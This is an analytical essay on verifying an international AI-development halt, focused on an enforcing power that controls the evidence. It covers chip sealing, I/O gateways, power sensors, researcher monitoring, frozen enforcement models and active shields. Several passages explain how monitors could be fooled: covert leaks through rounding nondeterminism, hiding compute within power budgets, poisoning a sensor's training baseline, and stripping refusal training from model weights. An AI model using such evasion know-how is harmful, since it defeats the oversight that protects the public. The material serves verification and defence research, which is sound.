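The simplest way to show that a declared chip is not training anything is to turn it off and let inspectors confirm it has no power. A less drastic method is to restrict the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run an existing one. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers, but not the constant stream of updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors can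 check the cables without seeing anyone's code, but the method would stop working if researchers learned to train large models with much less communication between chips.

Allowing a data centre to run normally requires evidence about the computations themselves, and the owner will not want to hand over its models or its customers' data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway device that would collect this evidence while revealing very little. With the enforcing power as the owner and a rival as the inspector, it would work like this:

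1. The two sides seal the building so that data can enter or leave only through the gateway. This requires continuous physical monitoring of the site.
2. The gateway cleans the traffic. Internet data travels in packets, and some of the numbers attached to each packet are arbitrary, so a cheater could use them to spell out a message. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides have generated together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message.
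3. The gateway computes a *hash* of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data is. The rival receives only the hashes.
4. The enforcing power stores the full data and declares which computations produced it.
5. The rival picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The enforcing power cannot substitute more innocent data, because the hash would no longer match.
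6. A separate facility that both sides trust runs the declared computation again and compares the result with the record. The rival learns whether the two match and whether the rules allowed the work, but never sees the data.

Cankaya and colleagues design the gateway in detail and only outline the final re-run, which they leave to other researchers.

Random sampling means that the rival does not have to check everything. If a fraction q of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is

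1 − (1 − q)^k

With 3,200 checks, the rival has a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the data centre. If the owner falsifies only one in ten thousand, the rival needs about 32,000 checks for the same confidence. A single false record among a billion would almost certainly go undetected. Sampling therefore works well against schemes that need a lot of traffic, such as smuggling out a whole model, but poorly against a short message.

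The re-run has its own weakness. A language model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips do not always round numbers in the same order. If the checker tolerates these differences, a cheater can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one) this way. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for its own model.

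A more basic limitation is that the gateway monitors the edge of the data centre and not the chips inside. It makes a secretly trained model hard to get out of the building, but does not prevent the training. The enforcing power might leave the model where it is and extract only short, valuable answers. Cankaya and colleagues say that catching this would need further checks, such as taps on the links between chips and measurements of how hard the chips are working.

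In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a power meter alone is weak evidence about hidden computing. An owner can make declared work use less energy than the inspector expects and use the difference for hidden work. In their tests, an owner could hide computing equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work and observe how the chips were operating, the upper limit on hidden computing fell to about 6%, which is still equivalent to about 6,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

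Sensors are better at detecting the distinctive pattern of training than at accounting for every operation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on a single chip that detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Metering a whole facility might also work. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this method detected at least 87% of training runs within a day, even when the operator used the most effective disguise. But frontier training uses thousands of chips at once, and nobody has shown that these methods work at that scale against a government that keeps changing its tactics.

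### Six layers or one neutral building

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these tools into six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, is supposed to verify compliance without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

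Harack and colleagues put more weight on a single arrangement, in which special hardware in each data centre would record fingerprints of its computations and a *mutually verified data centre* would check them later. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains how the mutually verified data centre could work. Both sides would oversee the building and examine the code that runs there. The enforcing power would bring its private records, the inspector would bring its private tests, and only the result would come out. This protects the inspector's secrets too. If the enforcing power knew the tests in advance, it could prepare computations that passed them while breaking the rules.

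The two plans overlap, because the network taps and sensors that Baker and colleagues describe would also need small trusted computing clusters to analyse what they record. If one side secretly compromised those clusters, two of the six layers could fail together. The six-layer plan still has more backup, because a whistleblower does not depend on anyone's hardware. The Oxford plan has a clearer way to protect secrets, but depends heavily on one building.

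Baker and colleagues try to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while the Oxford report assumes that small data centres matter as well. The Oxford report's assumption fits the MIRI draft better, because 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit in three days.

Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. *Confidential computing* lets a chip process data that its operator cannot read, and recent Nvidia chips support it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used this kind of technology to run code they had all inspected on data they did not want to reveal. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

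Other parts will take longer. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues expected secure controls built into chips to take another two to five years, and knew of no significant progress since an estimate published more than a year earlier. The gateway might be quicker, because Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

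| Part | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Ordinary tools that are ready to use | Permission to enter |
| Satellite and power searches | Good results for undisguised sites above about 10 MW | Reliable ways to find small or disguised sites |
| Confidential computing | A commercial feature of recent chips | Protection against a determined great power |
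| Traffic gateway | A detailed design and a small software simulation | A working device and serious attempts to defeat it |
| Power and current sensors | Tests on individual chips and simulations of larger facilities | Tests on large clusters against operators who adapt |
| Controls built into chips | Proposals and early designs | Years of development, then time to replace or retrofit chips |
| Mutually verified data centre | Proposals | A secure design, a site and a finished building |

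### When the inspected state is the enforcer

Most of this research is about two states checking each other, or an international body checking its members. An enforcing power is harder to inspect because it controls the evidence, starting with the supply chain.

An American company, Nvidia, designs the vast majority of AI chips. If the United States were the enforcer, a rival that relied on Nvidia's sales records would be trusting evidence from the country it was trying to check. It could compare those records with counts from TSMC in Taiwan and from the South Korean firms that make memory, so a false total would escape notice only if their counts matched it. But Taiwan and South Korea both depend on American military support, so China might suspect them of helping to falsify the total.

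In an ordinary member state, the government could help inspectors by forcing companies to report their chips, searching financial and electricity records, and sending in the police. Inspectors couldn't rely on that help from the enforcing power if its own government were hiding the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that consolidating chips in declared facilities may not provide enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. Outsiders would then have to rely more on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

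The enforcing power probably also has the best satellites, and could use its knowledge of what they miss to build facilities just small enough to go unnoticed. China has its own satellites and spies, so it could still investigate the United States. Smaller countries might have to depend on images that one of the two chose to share. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so their estimate that sites of about 10,000 chips are mostly detectable may be too optimistic here.

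Challenge inspections might not solve the problem either. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the joint American and Chinese council approves these inspections. Taken by itself, that rule would let either country veto an inspection of its own sites. The refusal would at least be visible, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

Each side has reason to fear the other's equipment inside the data centre. The rival may worry that the enforcing power's chips or sensors will give false readings, while the enforcing power may worry that the rival's devices will steal its models or military plans. Examining the equipment first doesn't remove these risks. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique can guarantee a chip against tampering by a highly capable adversary. An attacker could alter the design,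 make tiny changes to the silicon or swap a component during packaging, and nobody could repair the damage once the chip was in use.

Harack and colleagues describe a wider conflict between transparency and security, in which the information that proves compliance may also make a state less safe. This conflict would be acute for an enforcing power, because its most sensitive data centres might contain the systems it uses to police the halt, and a complete register of its chips would also be a list of targets. The MIRI draft lists it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, but the state that owns them may see this as a risk.

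The most promising response to the equipment problem is to design the system so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. In the gateway design, each side would use its own processors, and simple glass splitters in the optical cables would give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other's work, without letting it interfere. This covers only the cables. A determined owner might still send signals by radio, through the power lines or even as heat, and Cankaya and colleagues leave preventing this to separate physical monitoring.

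Letting the rival install its own sensors also has limits. Kimpson's monitor learns what permitted work looks like from recordings made on the owner's chips. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording session, the monitor may classify training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work hid one kind of training completely. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and occasionally run some training themselves to test the alarm. Even this can mislead them, because in the same test the monitor still caught ordinary training almost every time while missing the disguised version.

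Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace more sophisticated methods, so giving inspectors access can make up for technology that is not ready. An enforcing power would then have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which its intelligence agencies would want to avoid. To address this concern, the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments are more likely to accept that arrangement, but it gives the enforcing power an obvious place to hide forbidden training, because enforcement AI would probably run at those sites.

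The draft is stricter when no available method gives enough assurance. The owner must then turn the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Checking this requires much less trust in electronics and exposes few secrets. An enforcing power could apply this rule to every chip it didn't need for permitted work, which would leave inspectors with fewer machines to understand. It would lose the use of those chips, and its rival would still have to worry about undeclared ones.

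An enforcing power has an unusually good opportunity to build up such a stock before the counting starts, since it helps decide when the halt begins. The best protection is to start counting early. Scher and Thiergart include chip tracking among the measures that governments would need to begin well before an agreement, along with building data centres that both sides can trust. If several countries kept independent records of chip production and sales for years before a halt, the enforcing power would find it much harder to hide 100,000 chips just before the first inspection.

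## Can outsiders check its researchers and secret programmes?

An enforcing power could declare every chip it owns and still pull ahead, because better algorithms let the same chips produce a more capable model. Algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a state could do that much computation in about 290 days. A rival therefore needs to know what the enforcing power's researchers are doing as well as where its chips are.

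### Research that needs few chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on chips might also limit research. To find out how much, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and estimated the computing power of the hardware.

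About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s. A colleague of Barnett's at MIRI compared the same data with the limits in the draft treaty. About two-thirds of the innovations needed fewer than 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold. Even perfectly enforced chip limits would have blocked only about a third of this research.

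The table gives four of Barnett's examples. The last column again assumes that an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Innovation | What it does | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents | Time to repeat the experiments on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into reusable pieces of words | 0.02 | 6 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 0.09 | 28 hours |
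| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 2.6 | 18 days |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | 51 | Negligible, but only a large cluster can test it |

These figures leave out a lot of computing. Barnett counts only published experiments, not failed attempts, earlier work or later tests at larger scale. The sample also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to conserve them, so they might have managed with fewer under a halt.

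The computing power used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Much of this research would then be out of reach for a university laboratory with 16 chips, but a government that had hidden 10,000 could still do it.

Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a secret project would therefore need larger tests, which are easier to detect. To try to catch these tests, inspectors under the MIRI draft would read the code before any declared training run above 10^22 FLOP and check that it used only techniques on the draft's approved list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

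This would make it hard to invent a method on a few hidden chips and then scale it up in a large declared data centre. It would not detect a state that did both the research and the training on undeclared chips. Developers can also improve a model by choosing better training data, which Scher expects to be hard to spot. The list would also be awkward for the enforcing power, because American companies would enter the halt with unpublished methods and would have to show Chinese inspectors any they wanted to keep using in monitored training.

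### How many researchers matter

If only a few people can advance frontier AI, inspectors could try to monitor them. Scher and colleagues estimate how many there are, but the number depends on how broadly the group is defined.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
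| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 has the clearest basis. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six leading models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish less about their staff. The estimate of how many people are critical rests on common opinion in the field. In his later study, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

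A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current pace. Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage many people, and guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Both estimates are described as very uncertain.

The amount of research that continues matters over a long halt. Suppose the threefold yearly fall in computing requirements slows in proportion to research effort. After ten years at a third of today's pace, the requirement would be 39 times smaller. At 10% of today's pace it would be three times smaller, and at 1% only about a tenth smaller.

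A ban would do much less to discourage researchers on the enforcing power's own secret project. The government that prosecutes illegal research could tell its employees that their work was authorised, pay them well and protect them from prosecution. The project would need only a few hundred of the right people, so a large fall in research worldwide would not reassure a rival that it had stopped.

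### Ways to watch people

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research, some of which are not ready to use. The MIRI draft also proposes tracking where important researchers work. If fifty specialists left their companies in the same month for jobs that nobody could describe, foreign intelligence agencies would have a reason to investigate. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a friendlier model. It helped former Soviet nuclear researchers find peaceful work to make them less likely to sell their skills.

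A determined government could evade tracking of its researchers by giving them convincing cover jobs or by recruiting people who had never worked at a well-known company. Tracking is also weak against a small project pursuing a new approach to AI, which Scher and colleagues concede might involve only a few researchers using ordinary computers.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and ask what they had done since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews can reveal where colleagues' accounts conflict with each other or with written records. But under the MIRI draft, a researcher's home government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so an American who wanted to reveal a US secret might have to do so in front of a US official. Lie detectors would not solve this problem, because scientists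 have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff.

Auditors would provide more continuous evidence. After a halt, a company such as OpenAI could keep selling access to its existing models, and the MIRI draft would let American and Chinese auditors work inside it to check that it was not developing better ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors at an AI company could read research plans, attend meetings and compare the company's records with what it released. Scher would add automated tools that scan all code for forbidden research and show the inspectors only suspicious findings, although both sides would have to trust the AI doing the scanning.

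AI companies have started to give outsiders this kind of access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

Such evaluators may also be unable to share their evidence with everyone else. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations.

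Chinese auditors would see the evidence themselves, so redactions in a published report would matter more to third countries than to China. But an American company would have the same reason to limit what the auditors could see as it would to redact the report. Even auditors with complete access to OpenAI would learn little about a government laboratory that had hired OpenAI's former staff.

Scher puts more faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to uncover secret programmes. The MIRI draft would require governments to protect people who report violations, offer asylum to them and their families, and void any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher also suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues worry that governments may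 see such rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. Payment may not always be necessary, because people on a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39% a year, or 92% over five years. The five-year chance would be just enough to deter the project in the earlier inspection example, where a lead was worth ten times the penalty. With 50 people, the chance falls to about 5% a year, or 22% over five years.

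Governments design real secret programmes to keep those chances low. They can choose loyal staff and tell each person only part of the plan, so an engineer might believe a training run was for an approved purpose. Legal protection helps only if the government respects it. A person who revealed a classified American programme to China would probably expect prosecution, whatever Washington had promised in the treaty.

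### Programmes that few legislators know about

Governments already know how to hide advanced military technology, even from most of their own officials. The US Defense Department protects its most sensitive work through *special access programmes*, which have stricter security rules than ordinary classification. Patell and Guest think new weapons developed with powerful AI might fall under these rules. An enforcing power could also hide forbidden AI research in such a programme.

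The US Department of Defense reports to Congress on its special access programmes. If a programme is *waived*, the Secretary of Defense can leave certain information out of these reports and share it only with the chair, senior opposition member, staff director and designated security manager of each defence and intelligence committee. Other members of Congress might never find out what the programme was doing.

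Patell and Guest suggest that the department stop using waived status for programmes derived from AI. Congress could go further and ban that status for certain AI weapons. They also suggest that the department promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, and that it involve the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who helps oversee the programmes, in diplomacy with rivals.

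Patell and Guest designed these reforms to show that the United States would not misuse an AI advantage. A promise to use weapons defensively does not show that the country has stopped developing stronger AI. Ending waived status is more relevant to a halt, because more legislators could discover a forbidden project and object to it. But they could not lawfully pass what they learned to Beijing, and some might approve of the project. A rival would also have to trust that the department was following the new rule, since a programme that broke it would not appear in the reports.

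Patell and Guest warn that the reforms could alarm rivals, who might take special rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are close. They still think the likely benefits outweigh this risk.

Covert operations abroad have similar gaps in oversight. The president normally must inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders, and can keep renewing that restriction. The law also allows for cases where the president gives no advance notice but informs the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest propose a fixed deadline and wider notification.

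A secret training run inside the United States would probably not count as covert action, because the legal definition concerns efforts to influence conditions abroad. Sabotaging a foreign AI project would count. If the United States were policing the halt, most of its legislators might therefore not know what enforcement AI it was using, and so could not reassure anyone else.

Foreign inspectors would have some access to secret sites. Under the MIRI draft, a government would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the council's approval, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The government could still easily erase files in that time, though removing thousands of chips would be hard. The draft also limits each country to 20 such inspections a year, which is few for a country with hundreds of military sites. Scher would prefer a system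 closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one.

Scher also suggests that leaders publicly order their officials to report secret AI work, even if a superior has authorised it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order would make it harder to recruit people for a forbidden project and might encourage whistleblowers. But a president who wanted a secret project could issue the same order, so it would give a rival little evidence of restraint.

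### When AI does the research

Watching researchers is useful only while research needs many of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. A task that takes an afternoon is only a small part of a research project, and people still have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

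Even so, the agents already produce more than three days of research output for every day that a human researcher works, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If that output were as useful as a person's, 125 people with agents could match 500 people without them. In the whistleblower example, the chance of a leak over five years would fall from 92% to less than 50%. That overstates the effect today, because agents cannot replace people at everything, but the rate at which they complete tasks doubled in seven months.

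The MIRI draft assumes that AI models cannot yet advance AI research substantially just by being run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do so. They wanted a halt to begin before that changed, because governments would otherwise have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. OpenAI's results suggest that companies are close to building models that can do this, or may already have built them. Since the draft lets states keep running old models, an enforcing power could use a legal model to do forbidden research.

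Scher proposes several defences. Software could read the requests and answers in monitored data centres and look for AI research, or chips could refuse to run any model that inspectors had not approved. Both would work only on monitored chips, and users might fool the software by disguising their requests. A future agreement could also keep new models bad at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. This would not affect capable models companies have already trained.

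AI systems that do research are easier to inspect than human researchers in one respect, because recording everything a model does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a person does. But a model is easy to copy, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it. To automate forbidden research in secret, a state needs unmonitored chips and a copy of a sufficiently capable model. Most countries would have to steal the model or use one that a developer had released publicly, but the United States and China could take one from their own companies.

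Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research limits. Today a covert project needs both chips and experts, and inspectors might detect it through either. Once AI can do most of the research, the project will need only the chips. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power slows frontier research, so it is uncertain how many chips the project would need. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If that remains true, even a project with thousands of AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and inspectors might still be able to find a large enough stock of chips.

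## What AI could the enforcer keep without undermining its promise?

An enforcing state that shut down all its AI would give rivals little to worry about, but it might then be unable to police the halt. It will probably want to keep some AI for enforcement, such as software that searches satellite images, breaks into suspicious networks or guides weapons. How much this should alarm rivals depends on whether the state can keep its policing tools separate from tools for building stronger AI.

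### A frozen general model

The simplest arrangement is for the enforcer to keep the best existing model and stop improving it. The MIRI draft would allow this, since states could keep running the models they had when the halt began. The enforcer could use its model to read intercepted messages, search shipping records and look for weaknesses in a hidden project's computers.

A rival would first need to know which model the enforcing power had frozen, because AI companies have unreleased models. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three such models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If a halt had begun that month, a rival that knew only the public model would have underestimated what the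 United States was keeping.

Once the two sides agree on the model, it is fairly easy to check that it hasn't been trained further. The enforcing power could give its rival a hash of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors at a monitored data centre could later recompute the hash, which any further training would change. This would not rule out a second copy at a secret site, where the enforcing power could resume training.

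A rival might also want stricter rules than the draft's, which prohibit further training of an existing model only above 10^23 FLOP and require no approval below 10^22. Developers can improve a model considerably after pretraining through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, from Anthropic's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. The two sides would have to ban all further training, however small the run, to freeze an enforcement model properly.

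### Why freezing training does not freeze capability

Even if a model's weights never change, its owner can get more out of it by using more computing power to run it. The owner can let the model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times, or run thousands of copies as a team of agents.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a protected network on each attempt, and that it can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

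1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem will often repeat the mistake, and some tasks will stay out of its reach however many copies work on them. But an intruder usually knows when it has got in, so hacking benefits from many attempts.

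The owner can also improve the software around the model, for example by giving it better tools or a better way to divide work among agents. None of this counts as training, so the FLOP limits don't apply. A rival that wanted the enforcing power's abilities to stay roughly constant would need a limit on the number of chips running the model and regular tests of the whole system. Hardware monitoring could help verify the chip limit, but the tests would have to cover some of the enforcing power's most secret software.

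### Narrow surveillance systems

The enforcing power could keep a set of small systems, each trained for one job, instead of a general model. One might look for cooling equipment in satellite images, another for the pattern of AI training in power readings, and a third for unusual shipments of chips. None of them could write code or do research, so they would be of little use for building superintelligence.

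The rival would have to verify that each system was as narrow as the enforcing power claimed. Inspectors could examine its size, its training data and the kinds of output it can produce. A program whose only output is the probability that a photograph shows a data centre can't plan a cyberattack. The enforcing power might still resist inspection, because thorough testing would reveal which kinds of data centre the program misses.

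Narrow systems are easy to repurpose for surveillance or war. With different training photographs, a program that finds cooling towers might find missile launchers, and a system that tracks AI researchers could track dissidents. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance among the ways AI could concentrate power. They concede that their own agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism, though less than they see in the current trajectory. Keeping only narrow systems would therefore offer more reassurance that the enforcer is observing the halt itself than that it won't dominate others.

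They would also be limited as policing tools. They could help treaty inspectors find buildings and chips, but a lone enforcer that had to break into a hidden project's networks would still want a general model.

### Removing dangerous capabilities

The enforcer could also keep a general model that is guaranteed not to do what rivals fear most. Patell and Guest distinguish two forms of this guarantee: the model may be unable to do something dangerous, such as designing a superweapon, or it may be able to but refuse, even when its operator gives the order.

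Dangerous abilities may develop as a by-product of making a model more capable in general, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Controls built into the chips might eventually enforce limits on these abilities, but they are still years from being ready.

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests relatively easily, but that training is also relatively easy to remove. Users have often got models to do things they were trained not to do, and anyone with the weights, as the enforcing power would have, can easily undo the training. The enforcer's rival would need to know that the model refused during the test and that nobody had altered it since.

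Even a model that always refused to design weapons could contribute to them indirectly, by helping to invent a material or sensor that the armed forces could then use without AI. Patell and Guest point out that the guarantee might have to cover these *dual-use* inventions too, which could prevent AI from helping with much useful science.

They also suggest the more modest step of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specs*, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. The government could audit any removal of these guarantees and limit access to versions without them. They think this would have some value as a signal even if officials could get around it fairly easily.

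An AI used to enforce a halt needs some of the dangerous abilities. It must be able to hack, for instance, to disrupt a hidden project's computers. The enforcing power could more reasonably give up a model's ability to do AI research, but hacking and AI research both require excellent programming. Scher's idea of limiting code to 5% of a model's training data would probably make the model worse at both. A rival should therefore expect a good cyber model to be at least a useful AI research assistant.

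### The succession problem

A model with reliable restraints might still help build one without them, which Patell and Guest call the *succession* problem. AI systems already help developers create the next generation, so a guarantee about today's system means little if that system can work on an unrestrained successor.

They describe a possible solution in which a system would help build a successor only if the successor came with the same guarantee. The successor would apply the same condition to the system after it, and so on.

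Every system in such a chain would have to pass on the guarantee intact. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance of the guarantee surviving ten generations would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Developers can't yet steer even one generation reliably. Patell and Guest add that a working mechanism would also create risks. People may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent an accident, and the mechanism would be designed to make that harder. Someone could also use it to lock in malicious or badly chosen principles.

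A halt reduces the problem by forbidding the successor. The enforcing power could still break the halt, and a frozen model that can do research would help it do so. A refusal built into the model restrains only that model, because engineers could do the work themselves or use a copy with the refusal removed.

A more practical safeguard is to separate enforcement AI from the means of building new AI. It would run on machines with no training code and no spare chips, and inspectors would have a record of what it did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a milder rule for companies. For a period after training a new model, they would not develop stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The enforcing power would have to accept that restriction for as long as the halt lasted.

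### Active shields

*Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. Weapons that can defend a country have usually been useful for attacking others too, but an active shield would sense its surroundings and fire only in response to aggression. If it worked, its owner could not use it for a *first strike*, a surprise attack meant to prevent the victim from hitting back.

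Patell and Guest set out what would have to be true for this to reassure anyone:

- Rivals would have to be confident that the weapon really was an active shield, that its owner could not remove the constraint, and that the owner was not building replacements without it.
- Active shields would have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal, since the owner could otherwise attack with its other weapons.
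- Neither side could be able to fool the shield about whether an attack was under way. The owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

The last condition would also complicate negotiations, because each side would have a reason to argue for triggers that it secretly knew how to fake.

A simpler constraint is a geofence, which disables a weapon in certain places. A Minuteman III nuclear missile could be programmed to switch itself off if it entered a particular country's airspace, even if its target was within range. The missile would only need to determine its location, which is much easier than judging who had started a war. The locks that already prevent anyone from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals rather than the government that owns the weapons.

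Active shields are poorly suited to enforcing a halt by force. The enforcing power might need to bomb a secret data centre in a country that has attacked nobody, which a purely defensive weapon is supposed to be unable to do. It could add forbidden AI development to the list of triggers, but the weapon would then need to detect a secret training run, which even inspectors find difficult. A geofence that kept the weapons out of the rival's territory would be clearer and more reassuring, but it would also prevent the enforcing power from using them against forbidden projects there.

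Even a perfect active shield would be evidence of how the enforcing power would use its weapons, not of whether it was training stronger AI. The shield could reduce the rival's potential losses from a secret breach, but only while the enforcing power had no other way to attack. A stronger AI might help the enforcing power design new weapons that lacked the constraint, which is the succession problem again.

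### The pressure to update

If the enforcing power freezes its AI, illegal projects may still improve theirs with the same number of chips by using better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, such estimates combine the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute to distinguish gains due to better software from gains due to more computing.

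At that rate, hidden chips could do 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much after three years. Ten thousand of them could do what once took 2.16 million, and 100,000 could do what once took 21.6 million, roughly the number of frontier AI chips in the world today. Even the slower, threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use would give a frozen enforcer reason to worry.

Research restrictions should slow this. The table covers the MIRI researchers' guesses, from a third to a hundredth of the current pace, and assumes progress slows in proportion to research effort. The last column shows how long it would take before a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be trained within the draft's limit of 10^24.

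| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain in three years | What 10,000 hidden chips would be worth | Time until a 10^26 model needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 216 times | 2.16 million | 2.6 years |
| One third | 6 times | 60,000 | 8 years |
| One tenth | 1.7 times | 17,000 | 26 years |
| One hundredth | 1.06 times | 10,600 | 260 years |

A frozen enforcement model might remain adequate for many years if research ran at a tenth of its current pace, but at the current pace it could be badly outdated before the enforcing power's next election.

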